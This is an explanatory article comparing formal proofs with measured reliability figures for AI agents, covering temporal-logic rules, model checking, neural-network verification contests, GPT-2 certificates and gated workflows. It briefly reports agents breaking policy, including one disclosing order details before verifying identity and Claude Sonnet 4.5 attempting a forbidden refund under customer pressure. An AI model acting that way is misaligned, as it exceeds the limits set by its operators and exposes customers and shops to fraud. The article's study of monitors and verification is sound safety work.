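# Formal verification of AI agent behaviour, and why reliability reviews leave it aside

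## What do a proof and a reliability figure each say about an AI agent?

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove or disprove that a system obeys a precisely stated rule. It was developed for programs and computer chips. Amir Pnueli proposed a logic for rules about the order of events in 1977, and automatic methods for checking such rules followed in the early 1980s. Engineers have since built proofs about processors, compilers and an entire operating-system kernel. In the last few years, researchers have tried to do the same for AI agents, which are systems in which a language model chooses a sequence of actions, such as calls to software tools, to carry out a task like changing a flight or settling a customer's complaint.

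Most of what is known about how agents behave comes from repeated trials rather than proofs. Researchers run an agent many times, count the failures and report a rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats reliability as an "empirically measurable property" of agent behaviour and scores 15 language models by such counts. A proof and a measured rate establish different things, but they are easy to confuse because "formally verified" and "99.8% compliant" both sound like "safe".

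### The refund rule

A shop's customer-service agent might be able to look up orders, verify a customer's identity, issue refunds and hand a conversation to a human. It must never issue a refund before verifying the customer's identity.

Researchers test agents on cases close to this example. *trajectory-judge* (2026) uses a refund agent for an online retailer, and the first of its eight rules is to verify the customer's identity before acting on the order. The retail policy in τ-bench, a suite of simulated customer-service tasks, also requires the agent to confirm the user's ID before doing anything else. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which an agent skipped this step despite a guardrail, a second language model that checks the first one's output against written policy. A simulated customer, Sofia Li, asked to return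 a digital camera, and the agent looked up the order and disclosed its details without first confirming who she was.

Kamath and colleagues describe an agent's run as a loop in which the surrounding software passes the conversation to the language model, reads a tool call from the model's output, executes the call and appends the result to the conversation. A run is therefore a finite list of steps, and one can ask at each step which facts hold.

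A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The English sentence about refunds nearly qualifies, but a program cannot check English reliably, so engineers write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events:

G(refund → O verified)

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. *Refund* is true at a step where the agent calls the refund tool, and *verified* is true at a step where an identity check succeeds. O stands for "once", so "O verified" is true at a step if *verified* is true then or was true at any earlier step. The arrow means "if … then" and is false only where the left side is true and the right side is false, so a step without a refund always satisfies it. G stands for "globally" and requires the whole bracket to hold at every step of the run.

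The formula holds in a conversation where the agent looks up the order, verifies the customer and then issues the refund. If the agent looks up the order and issues the refund before verifying the customer, the formula fails at the second step, and verifying afterwards does not repair it. Both conversations contain the same three calls, each acceptable on its own, so a guard that checks one call at a time cannot detect the violation. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) builds test cases of this kind, including "refund only after a policy check".

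Notation varies between papers. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* avoids the backward-looking operator O and writes, in effect, "no refund until the check, or no refund ever", which rules out the same runs. *VIGIL* (2026), a system that enforces rules on agents as they run, uses a box for "always" and a marked diamond for "at some earlier point". *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, gives the example G(¬auth ⇒ ¬access), which means that no data access occurs in any state where the agent is unauthenticated. This rule doesn't need O because *auth* is a standing condition, whereas *verified* in the refund rule is a momentary event.

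### What a proof covers

Nobody can apply the formula directly to the shop's agent, because the agent is a huge neural network plus databases, servers and whatever the customer types. The proof needs a model, which here means a mathematical description of the system that is simple enough to reason about, not a language model. A common form is the Kripke structure, which consists of a set of states, the states where a run can start, a list of which states can follow which, and a label on each state recording the facts that hold there. The description need not predict what the language model will choose. One approach in the literature that Dantas and colleagues review treats the language model as a source of arbitrary choices, so the rule must hold for anything the surrounding software permits.

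Model checking is an automatic search of all the states such a model can reach. To check the refund rule, the designer adds one bit to every state, which starts off and is switched on by a successful identity check. The checker then searches for a way to reach a refund with the bit still off. If there is none, the rule holds for the model; otherwise, the checker returns the path as a counterexample. For example, the agent might hand the conversation to a human who hands it back, and the designer might have forgotten that a returned conversation skips the identity check. A tester might need a very long time to find that path, but the search finds it because it covers every path. The main limitation is the number of states, which Dantas and colleagues note grows exponentially with the length of the plan. They say current verified systems can handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, apart from checks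 on finite workflow graphs fixed in advance.

Theorem proving replaces the search with a derivation. An engineer specifies that the refund function may be called only when the customer's identity has been verified, and the prover has to show that all code that calls the function meets this condition, whatever the order number or amount. A proof can cover infinitely many inputs, though people often have to supply the intermediate facts needed to complete it. Dantas and colleagues rank theorem proving as the highest level of assurance in their review, but add that it currently works only for agents whose plans are written as code.

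Either method is worth having only if it is sound, meaning that it never reports a rule as proved when the model can break it. A checker that examined only the first ten steps of each run and then reported a proof for runs of any length would be unsound, since the bad refund could come at step eleven. Even a sound method can prove a rule for a model that doesn't resemble the shop, because soundness concerns only how the method relates to the model.

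A successful proof shows that no run of the model breaks the rule. This claim has no exceptions or error bars, but it is conditional on the model.

### What a reliability figure covers

Reliability has an older and equally exact meaning, the probability of failure-free operation for a specified period in a specified environment. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) takes this definition from software engineering. *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019) gives the standard formula as R(τ) = exp(−λτ), where λ is the failure rate and τ is the length of operation. If the shop's agent breaks the refund rule at a rate of 0.002 per conversation, R over a thousand conversations is exp(−2), or about 0.14. An agent that follows the rule in 99.8% of conversations therefore has roughly a one in seven chance of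 getting through a thousand without a violation.

The definition assumes that someone has decided what counts as a failure and has a way to detect one. An agent that refunds the right person without checking has failed under the refund rule, though the shop's accountant might not care. Detection can also go wrong. Reliability engineers call the procedure that decides whether a failure occurred the oracle. Rabanser and colleagues measure compliance as the share of tasks without violations, and their oracle is a language model.

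A reliability figure also depends on an operational profile, the distribution of demands that the system meets in use. If P(x) is the probability of meeting demand x and q(x) is the chance that the agent fails on it, the overall failure probability is the sum of P(x)·q(x) over all demands. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the simpler case of a deterministic program, where q(x) is 0 or 1. Suppose the shop's agent fails one time in ten when a customer claims that a colleague has already checked their identity, and never otherwise. It then fails 0.2% of the time if 2% of customers make that claim, and 2% of the time if 20% do. Zhao recounts a real case in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another, so changing the assumed mix of the two tasks substantially changed its inferred reliability.

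Lastly, a reliability figure presupposes a statement of the operating conditions: the language model version, the prompt, the tools, and the number of conversations or hours. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) suggests that cycles of use may suit AI systems better than calendar time. If the shop switches to a newer language model, the old figure applies to a system it no longer runs.

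The claim "the rule was broken in 2 of 1,000 runs" needs no further support as a record of what happened, but it needs quite a lot as a forecast. Zhao lists the conditions under which such a count supports a simple estimate: the tests are independent draws from the profile of real use, the configuration stays fixed, each test starts from the same reset state, and the oracle is accurate. If these conditions hold, the best estimate is 0.2%, and the standard one-sided 95% upper bound is about 0.63%. Even a thousand runs with no violation would leave a bound of about 0.3%. If the thousand runs were fifty scripted conversations repeated twenty times each, they carry less information about new customers than a thousand independent conversations would.

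Whether a service is accepted can depend on the gap between the estimate and the upper bound. Zhao gives the hypothetical example of a billing-support service that must show, with 95% confidence, that its probability of serious failure is below 2.5% per conversation. The estimate is 1.8%, but the upper bound is 2.9%, so the evidence does not support acceptance. Zhao limits the method to language-model services and leaves its extension to full agents as open research. How far the classical definition applies to agents at all is disputed.

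### How a true claim can mislead

A proof that no run of an agent's model breaks a rule can be correct even if the agent broke that rule in 2 of 1,000 runs. Suppose the model labels only calls to the refund tool as refunds, but the agent can also use a general order-editing tool to set an order's status to "refunded" and trigger the payment. The proof is correct for the model, but in the two bad runs the agent issued refunds through the editing tool, which the model doesn't label as refunds. The proof could not reveal this gap, but checking the agent's runs did. The sensible response is to fix the model and prove the rule again.

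A proof can give false comfort even when it covers every route to a refund. If *verified* becomes true whenever the identity tool returns an answer, it becomes true even when the answer is "user not found". The agent could also verify Anna and then refund Ben's order without violating G(refund → O verified), because the formula doesn't specify whose identity or whose order. Kamath and colleagues close these gaps in their own rule for order look-ups, which requires that the identity check succeeded, that the user it found owns the order, and that the order exists. An agent that refuses every request also satisfies the formula, so Dantas and colleagues measure enforcement by the safe success rate, the share of tasks completed correctly without breaking the safety rule at any step, on which such an agent scores zero.

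The statistical claim is most misleading when someone is deliberately looking for the agent's weakness. Suppose both violations came from customers who claimed that a colleague had already checked them. Ordinary customers rarely say this, but once fraudsters learn that it works, they will say it every time, and the relevant failure rate is then one in ten. Zhao points out that attackers choose their inputs in response to the defences, so a low average failure rate does not establish security. In one test by Kamath and colleagues, a scripted customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account instead of the original credit card, with instructions to push back if refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund, although its instructions forbade it. Even without attackers, a shop with 100,000 conversations a month should expect about 200 violations at a failure rate of 0.2%.

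People can also read too much into a failed proof. A counterexample is a path that the model allows, however rarely anyone takes it. Zhao cites a 1984 study by Edward Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. Software with many faults can therefore be very reliable. A rare counterexample hardly matters for a rule about greeting customers politely. For the refund rule, one reachable path may be enough, because a thief can use it repeatedly. This is the main reason to want a universal claim about some rules and to accept a rate for others.

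### Where a proof can attach

An agent has several parts, and the choice of part determines what the model describes.

- **The neural network:** the model is the network itself, treated as a fixed mathematical function from input numbers to output numbers.
- **The workflow:** the model is the graph of steps and branches in the software around the language model, which *Agentproof* (2026), for instance, checks before the agent runs.
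- **The individual action:** the model is the record of calls so far together with the next proposed call, which a runtime monitor, a program that checks each action against the specification during a run and may block it, compares with the rule.

The refund rule applies naturally to the workflow and to individual actions, where "refund" and "verified" correspond to events the software can detect. Either word is much harder to define as a condition on a neural network's numerical inputs and outputs.

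## What can be proved about a neural network?

Once training has fixed its weights, a neural network is a mathematical function. It takes a list of numbers x, for instance the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and computes another list f(x), for instance a score for each label the photograph might get. To prove something about it, an engineer picks a region X of inputs and a property P of outputs and tries to establish:

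for every x in X, f(x) satisfies P

Researchers call this robustness verification, after its most common use. In that use, X is the set of images that differ from a given photograph by at most ε in every pixel, and P is the condition that the correct label keeps the highest score. Suppose ε is one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. A tiny colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, and each can fall by one step, stay the same or rise by one step. X then contains up to 3^3072 images, a number with 1,466 digits, so testing them all is infeasible.

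Solvers search for an input in X whose output violates P. If they find one, anyone can confirm it by running the network. If they show that none exists, the property holds. A method is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches one of these two results. A sound method can still be incomplete, meaning that it sometimes returns "unknown".

### A network with two hidden units

Most of the difficulty comes from one function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The unit is called active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise.

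Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere between 0 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
y = h₁ + h₂

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5.

The method that needs the least computation passes intervals through the network. Since each input lies in [0, 1], x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ both lie in [−1, 1]. The ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so h₁ and h₂ each lie in [0, 1] and their sum lies in [0, 2]. The true maximum might be anything up to 2, so the method has neither proved the property nor found a counterexample. It fails because interval arithmetic treats h₁ and h₂ as unrelated and allows both to equal 1 at once, which would require x₁ to exceed x₂ by 1 and x₂ to exceed x₁ by 1.

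Splitting the inputs into two cases fixes this. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit is inactive, h₂ is 0, and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, the first unit is inactive and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1 and the property holds.

Straight-line bounds prove that y ≤ 1 without splitting the problem into cases. Write z for x₁ − x₂. For z between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) lies on or below the line (z + 1)/2. So h₁ ≤ (z + 1)/2 and, by the same argument for −z, h₂ ≤ (1 − z)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels z and leaves y ≤ 1. This works because both bounds are written in terms of z, the difference on which both units depend. Zonotopes, which are boxes sheared to record such dependence, serve the same purpose. According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), they came from work on verifying systems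 that combine software and physics, and researchers first applied them to neural networks in 2018. In deep networks, the small gaps between line and curve build up from layer to layer, and most hard problems still need to be split into cases.

### How the solvers work

One family of solvers extends satisfiability solving, the automatic search for values that meet a set of logical and arithmetical constraints. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) adapted the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear constraints. The solver represents each ReLU by two variables, its input and its output, and allows their values to violate the ReLU function temporarily while it works on the linear constraints. It then repairs the violations one at a time. It assumes that a unit is active or inactive only if repairs don't settle that unit, and it backtracks if the assumption leads to a contradiction.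 Earlier dedicated tools had handled a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

Integer programming gives each ReLU a switch a that must be 0 or 1. If the unit's input z is known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u, four linear inequalities pin down its output h:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0. A general-purpose optimiser can then search for the network's largest possible output. Both approaches are complete for ReLU networks.

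Bound propagation is incomplete on its own, as the interval calculation showed, but combining it with branching makes it complete for ReLU networks. The solver first computes bounds for the whole region. If they are too loose to prove the property, it picks an undecided unit, splits the problem into one case where the unit is active and one where it is inactive, and computes tighter bounds for each. It drops every branch where the bounds prove the property. A branch with no undecided units left is a linear problem, which linear programming solves exactly. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, use smooth functions such as softmax. With these functions, no finite number of splits makes the problem linear, and the solver may never decide a borderline property.

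The leading approach now adds branching to fast bounds and runs on graphics processors. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on an annual contest in which the organisers run competing tools on the same problems with the same hardware budget. The entries included a deliberately simple baseline that searches for counterexamples and then tries bounds without branching. It proved 544 properties in the main track, while the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982.

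### Why the cases multiply

In the two-unit example, two units with two states each allow four combinations, but only two matter because the units' inputs are always opposite in sign. Not every network allows this reduction. If a network has n inputs, each between −1 and 1, and each feeds its own ReLU, all 2^n combinations of active and inactive occur. Katz and colleagues note that a solver which encodes each ReLU as an either-or choice faces 2^n sub-problems in the worst case. For 300 units, that is about 2 × 10^90.

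Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which is a strong reason to doubt that any algorithm can do it quickly for every network. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a method that could quickly find one whenever one exists would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast general method.

One of those problems, Boolean satisfiability, is easy to turn into a question about a network. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Let each variable be a network input between 0 and 1, with 0 for false and 1 for true. In that range, ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1, so a first output that adds up this expression for every input is zero only when all the inputs are 0 or 1. For those inputs,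 ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 when the example clause is false and 0 when it is true, so a second output can count the false clauses by adding up one such expression per clause. Some input makes both outputs zero exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause. A method that can always decide whether such an input exists can therefore decide satisfiability too, and n variables have 2^n possible assignments.

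Some networks are much easier to verify than the worst case. Ladner and colleagues include 100 networks built from such formulas, with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved every one. On a set of aircraft-control networks with 300 ReLUs each, *Out of the Shadows* (2025) reports an average of about 650 sub-problems per question and a maximum of 36,134. With good bounds, the solver can settle most units without splitting on them, but nobody can guarantee in advance that a given network will be easy to verify.

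### Collision avoidance, with and without the aircraft

Those aircraft-control networks have become the field's standard test. They come from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype uses 45 networks. Each takes five inputs describing the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and outputs a score for each of five advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score, which is either "clear of conflict" or a turn.

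Katz and colleagues proved several properties of these networks, including that the advisory is always "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never "clear of conflict" if the intruder is close enough and on a collision course. They also proved that small disturbances to certain inputs don't change the advisory. Some of the original checks took days, and a few never finished. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues set a limit of 116 seconds for each of the 186 standard questions, and three tools solved all of them. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47, so a complete solver can refute a requirement as well as confirm it.

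None of these questions is about whether two aircraft collide. An advisory changes the aircraft's course, the new course changes the next set of inputs, and the networks run again. Bak and Tran analysed this closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022). They rounded the aircraft's state to a grid to make the number of cases finite, then worked backwards from collisions to see whether a safe starting position could lead to one. Their assumptions favoured the system: perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every advisory, ideal manoeuvres, and an intruder that only flies straight. When the proof failed, they refined the grid until they found starting positions from which the original networks, without any rounding, also steered the aircraft into a collision.

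The collisions arose from sequences of advisories, so they don't contradict the 2017 proofs, which covered only single advisories in stated regions. The result also applies only to the early prototype.

### How large the networks can be

The contest had 8 teams and 16 main-track problem sets in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A year later it had 11 teams and 24 sets, and the winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track questions, or 94%. The winner's results by type of network, given below as Ladner and colleagues report them, are more informative than the total.

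| Networks | Parameters | Varying inputs | Proved | Refuted | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
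| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the table has a perfect score, though on only 18 questions, some of which allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller, yet the winner left 77 of their 200 questions unresolved. Their designers had already made them easier to verify by using only two or three layers and a form of normalisation that is easier to analyse. They had also removed the questions that a basic method could prove and those where an attack had found a counterexample, so the 61.5% success rate covers only the harder questions that remained.

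Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties. Ladner and colleagues warn that this problem set may not expose unsound results, because it contains almost no problems with a known counterexample. The organisers recorded ten wrong answers by ACT elsewhere, which is reason enough not to rely on its 200 reported proofs. Even the winner gave one wrong answer, on a problem set with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Solvers are large programs with bugs, and in the longer term the organisers want to require each one to output a proof that a separate program can check.

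A network's designers can also make proofs easier through training, though this lowers accuracy. One image classifier in the contest labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and solvers could prove the label stable under changes of up to 2/255 for 66.0%. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the corresponding figures were only 57.2% and 35.5%. Each proof covers the neighbourhood of one known image, so a new image needs a new proof. To turn the share of certified images into a reliability estimate, an engineer would also have to weight the neighbourhoods by the operational profile.

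The two sentence classifiers are the closest examples to the shop's agent. One is meant to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical queries. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers generated rewordings of each sentence, drew the smallest box around the resulting points, and checked whether the small classifier gives the same verdict everywhere in the box. The solvers settled all 1,080 cases, and in 662 of them the verdict changed somewhere in the box. These proofs don't cover the language model that produced the numbers. The box may also miss a rewording nobody generated, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence. Faster solvers won't solve the problem of defining "the same request" in numbers.

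### What has been certified for language models

This literature barely covers large language models. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 46 studies published from 2020 to mid-2025. It finds that scaling to large and complex models remains a gap, and lists language models among the directions for future work.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* was an early attempt to prove properties of transformers. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to pick the largest of K numbers and proved lower bounds on their accuracy over all possible inputs. Running the network on every input always gives such a bound, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with K. The researchers instead worked out what algorithm the weights implement and used that understanding to shorten the proof. Across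 102 proof strategies, they found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network and that more faithful accounts of the mechanism gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was error with no structure to exploit, which compounded as the proof moved through the network.

Two papers from September 2026 combine proof and interpretability to study GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its smallest version has 124 million parameters, far fewer than the models in current agents have.

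*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies a language model's behaviour under small changes to its embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the model converts each token (a word or part of a word). Some of the certificates concern attention heads, the components that determine how strongly each token draws on the others. An earlier study had assigned two heads in the first layer the same role, spotting repeated names. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 sentences, with changes of up to 0.0005 in every embedding value. They could certify that one head keeps attending most to the same token in all 60 sentences, but could certify this for the other head in only one. Inspecting one input at a time doesn't reveal this difference.

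They also certify the whole model from input to output, and say that they know of no earlier result at this size. However, where a result spans several layers, the method replaces the layers with a linear approximation and needs a bound on the error. The researchers estimate that error from samples and multiply it by a safety factor. They found no counterexample in 450 trials, and can fall back on a looser, fully analytical bound, but an error estimated from samples doesn't give the guarantee that soundness requires. The certified regions are also tiny. The researchers calculate that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 cover only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token. No rewording of the input falls inside such a region, so the certificate protects only against disturbances that a customer couldn't cause by typing.

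In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) use more meaningful regions, built from synonyms of the words in a sentence. They bound the difference between a layer of GPT-2 and a simpler network that researchers use to interpret it. They analyse one layer at a time because the verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". At each layer, they collect sample values and build a region around them, whereas a full proof would carry one region from the input through all the layers.

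In the same study, replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token in 21% of cases. Some of those changes may be harmless, since a different word can reasonably lead to a different continuation. But in all of those cases the property "the next token stays the same" is false, so a sound verifier could not prove it even with a faster solver.

### Real numbers and computer numbers

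Solvers usually treat a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but computers round. The common 32-bit floating-point format can store every whole number up to 16,777,216 but only every second one just above that. Suppose a network adds 16,777,216 to its input and then subtracts it. With exact arithmetic the output equals the input, so a solver can prove that inputs between 0.9 and 1 give outputs of at least 0.9. On 32-bit hardware the sum rounds back to 16,777,216 and the output is 0. If the program instead cancels the two large numbers before adding the input, the output is correct. The same weights can therefore satisfy or violate a proved property depending on the order of operations, which varies between software libraries and processors.

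This network is contrived, but the organisers of the contest met the problem in practice. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier contests accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small margin, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers ran counterexamples in one fixed software environment, where they had to satisfy the specification exactly. A counterexample whose output missed by up to 0.0001 drew no penalty, but it could not overturn another tool's proof. The organisers call the rule a compromise because the fixed environment also rounds numbers.

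Rounding errors can invalidate a proof mainly where the margin is small. In the two-unit example, the true maximum is 1 and the limit is 1.5, while 32-bit rounding errors are around one ten-millionth. An engineer can require such a margin everywhere, provided someone has bounded the deployed network's total rounding error. A solver can also widen its own bounds to allow for rounding. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor, according to its developers. The winner and runner-up ran on graphics processors, and neither team claims such soundness in its description of its tool.

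### One output and a long run

A robustness proof shows that a network's output stays the same across a region of inputs, but not that the output is right. If the shop's agent would refund an unverified customer who sounds upset enough, a robustness proof around that conversation would confirm that the agent issues the same refund for every slight variation of the message.

The proof also covers only a single step. A language model produces one token at a time, and a tool call can take dozens. Even if the software always picks the top-ranked token, each token needs its own certificate, because the model reads its previous output before it produces the next one. Once the tool returns a result and the customer replies, the conversation has left the region that the engineer analysed. *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zheng, Baruah and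 Thompson, 2026) reports on a meeting where Zheng made the same complaint about self-driving cars and drones, for which robustness verification gives only "limited system-level guarantees".

A proof about one step can cover any number of steps if it shows that, from every state in a defined safe set, the network's action leads to another state in the set. A system that starts in the set then stays there, however long it runs. Two problem sets in the 2026 contest use this kind of reasoning for networks that control machines, and they include the machine's response in the function that the solver analyses. In one of them, the solver has to check the safe set of a control system across its whole bounded state space. The winner answered all 12 questions in that problem set, six with proofs and six with counterexamples. The systems have two to six state variables, and their designers can write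 down how each one responds to a command.

Nobody can write down how a customer will respond to a message. An engineer could let the customer type anything, as model checkers do, but the region X would then contain every possible conversation, and the largest region anyone has certified for GPT-2 contains only one sentence. The software around the language model is easier to describe, because programmers wrote its steps and branches in code that an engineer can read.

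## What can be proved about an agent's workflow before it runs?

The code around a language model fixes which tools the agent has, which calls it may make at a given moment, and what changes after each call. An engineer can write this down as a transition system, which is a Kripke structure that also lists the actions enabled in each state. The transition system includes no details of how the language model chooses, and assumes only that it may pick any enabled action at any time. If no sequence of enabled actions breaks a rule, the rule holds whatever the language model does. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) treats the language model as an adversary limited only by its tool-calling interface.

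### The refund rule with three tools

Suppose the shop's agent has three tools: verify, look up and refund. The refund rule depends only on whether an identity check has succeeded in this conversation, so two states are enough, unverified and verified. In a first version of the software, all three tools are enabled in both states. The model checker starts in the unverified state, tries each enabled action and returns a one-step counterexample in which the agent issues a refund before any identity check has succeeded.

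The engineer then adds a gate, which is ordinary code that enables the refund tool only in the verified state. The whole model now fits in a small table.

| State | Call | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Look up | Unverified |
| Unverified | Verify, and the check fails | Unverified |
| Unverified | Verify, and the check succeeds | Verified |
| Verified | Verify, look up or refund | Verified |

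The result of the identity check is also arbitrary, since it depends on the customer. The search visits both states, follows every row and stops. A refund occurs only in the last row, and the only way into the verified state is a successful check, so G(refund → O verified) holds for every run, however long.

Listing the runs one by one would never have achieved this. With three tools, there are 59,049 possible sequences of ten calls and about 3.5 billion of twenty, but all of them pass through the same two states. Metere lists sequences in one of his methods. With ten permitted kinds of action, one category for everything else and a limit of eight actions, he counts 11^8, or about 214 million sequences. On its own, this bounded check doesn't cover runs longer than eight actions.

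Common agent frameworks have developers define steps and the transitions between them, so many developers have already drawn the graph that such a search needs. *Agentproof* extracts the graph from four of these frameworks. To check that every path to a sensitive tool passes through human approval, it deletes the approval steps and searches from the workflow's first step. If the search still reaches the tool, that path is a counterexample. An engineer could check the refund rule the same way, by deleting the transition for a successful identity check and looking for another route to the refund.

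The search is fast, taking about a tenth of a second on a graph with 5,000 steps. It can also find faults that testing misses. In one workflow, it found a path on which an email draft skipped human review, which ten random runs had all missed. The researchers tested 18 workflows of 5 to 12 steps, and five had structural defects. Because they wrote the workflows themselves and seeded them with typical faults, this result shows that the tool can detect such defects but not how common they are.

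Proofs of this kind remain valid after changes that would make a reliability figure obsolete. The refund rule still holds if the shop switches to a newer language model, or if a fraudster finds a sentence that makes the model try to refund anyone. The proof depends on every refund going through the gate, the gate blocking disallowed calls in live conversations, and the workflow staying the same. Some frameworks let the workflow graph change during a run, and then somebody has to check it again.

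### Why nobody can prove that the refund arrives

The shop would also like to prove that a customer who is owed a refund eventually gets it. This proof fails because the unknown chooser can look up the same order forever, or keep chatting until the customer gives up. The model checker returns that loop as a counterexample, and no gate removes it because gates only take options away.

Logicians call the refund rule a safety property, because any violation happens at a definite step. A requirement that something eventually happens is a liveness property, because it is violated only if that thing never happens. Proving a liveness property usually requires a fairness assumption, for example that the language model will sooner or later pick any action that stays enabled. But the method was supposed to work without assumptions about how the model behaves.

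An engineer who needs the guarantee can instead remove the model's choice. Once the identity check has succeeded and the order qualifies, ordinary code can issue the refund without calling the language model. The proof then depends on the code and the payment service. The drawback is that the agent is a conventional program at that step.

We can also prove a weaker property, that a refund always remains reachable. In the gated model, some sequence of calls leads from either state to a refund. *Agentproof* includes a check of this type, which tests whether every reachable step can still lead to an exit. In one test workflow, a group of agents took turns brainstorming and had no way to stop.

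Permissions that agents can use up make it harder to prove what a workflow will do before it runs. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must delete two objects, A and B, once each. The software searches a list of permissions from the top and uses the first that fits. The list allows one deletion of B, then one deletion of A, and the task succeeds. A developer then widens the first permission to cover either object. The agent deletes A, which uses up the widened permission, and the remaining one doesn't cover B. The task fails, although the agent's permissions are broader than before. Worse, the agent can now delete A twice.

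Shivakumar and colleagues therefore check separately whether a change of permissions keeps every legitimate workflow possible and whether it allows a forbidden one. They use Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They tested the workflow check on 51 changes that they wrote themselves. All 21 that preserved the legitimate workflows passed, and none of the other 30 did. Raising an agent's limit from one sent report to two also passes this check because it breaks no workflow, even though it allows a second report that the original task forbade. Their proofs assume that calls happen one at a time and that services return the same results under both sets of permissions.

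Several agents working together can also block one another, each waiting for a message that never comes. In *TraceFix* (Xia, 2026), a language model writes a coordination protocol and a model checker checks it. When the checker finds a fault, the language model uses the counterexample to repair the protocol. Of 48 tasks, 62.5% passed at the first attempt and none needed more than four repairs. When agents ran the verified protocols, 14.1% of runs still got stuck, compared with 31.1% for unverified ones. Some tests deliberately injected faults. Each agent also receives its part of the protocol as a prompt, which it may fail to follow even if the protocol is flawless.

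*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) guarantees by construction that a workflow contains no such deadlock, but it does not formally treat language-model calls that never return, which it leaves to future work.

### A million states from twenty facts

The refund rule needed one yes/no fact. Each further independent fact, such as whether the order has shipped, whether the customer paid by gift card, or whether a manager has approved, doubles the number of states. Twenty such facts give 2^20, or 1,048,576, states. Thirty give over a billion and forty over a trillion. A refund amount between 0 and 1,000 dollars, counted in cents, has 100,001 possible values, so it multiplies the number of states about as much as seventeen yes/no facts do. Two agents running side by side, with a million states each, can form a trillion combinations. Engineers call this growth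 state explosion.

The worst case often doesn't arise, because the system can't reach most combinations. The state spaces in Xia's 48 tasks differ in size by six orders of magnitude, and the checker finished each one in under a minute. But these protocols describe only who sends what to whom and leave out the content of the messages.

The standard remedy is abstraction, which means leaving out details. If the shop's rules only distinguish refunds above and below 200 dollars, the engineer can replace the 100,001 amounts with two categories. The drawbacks depend on which details the engineer leaves out.

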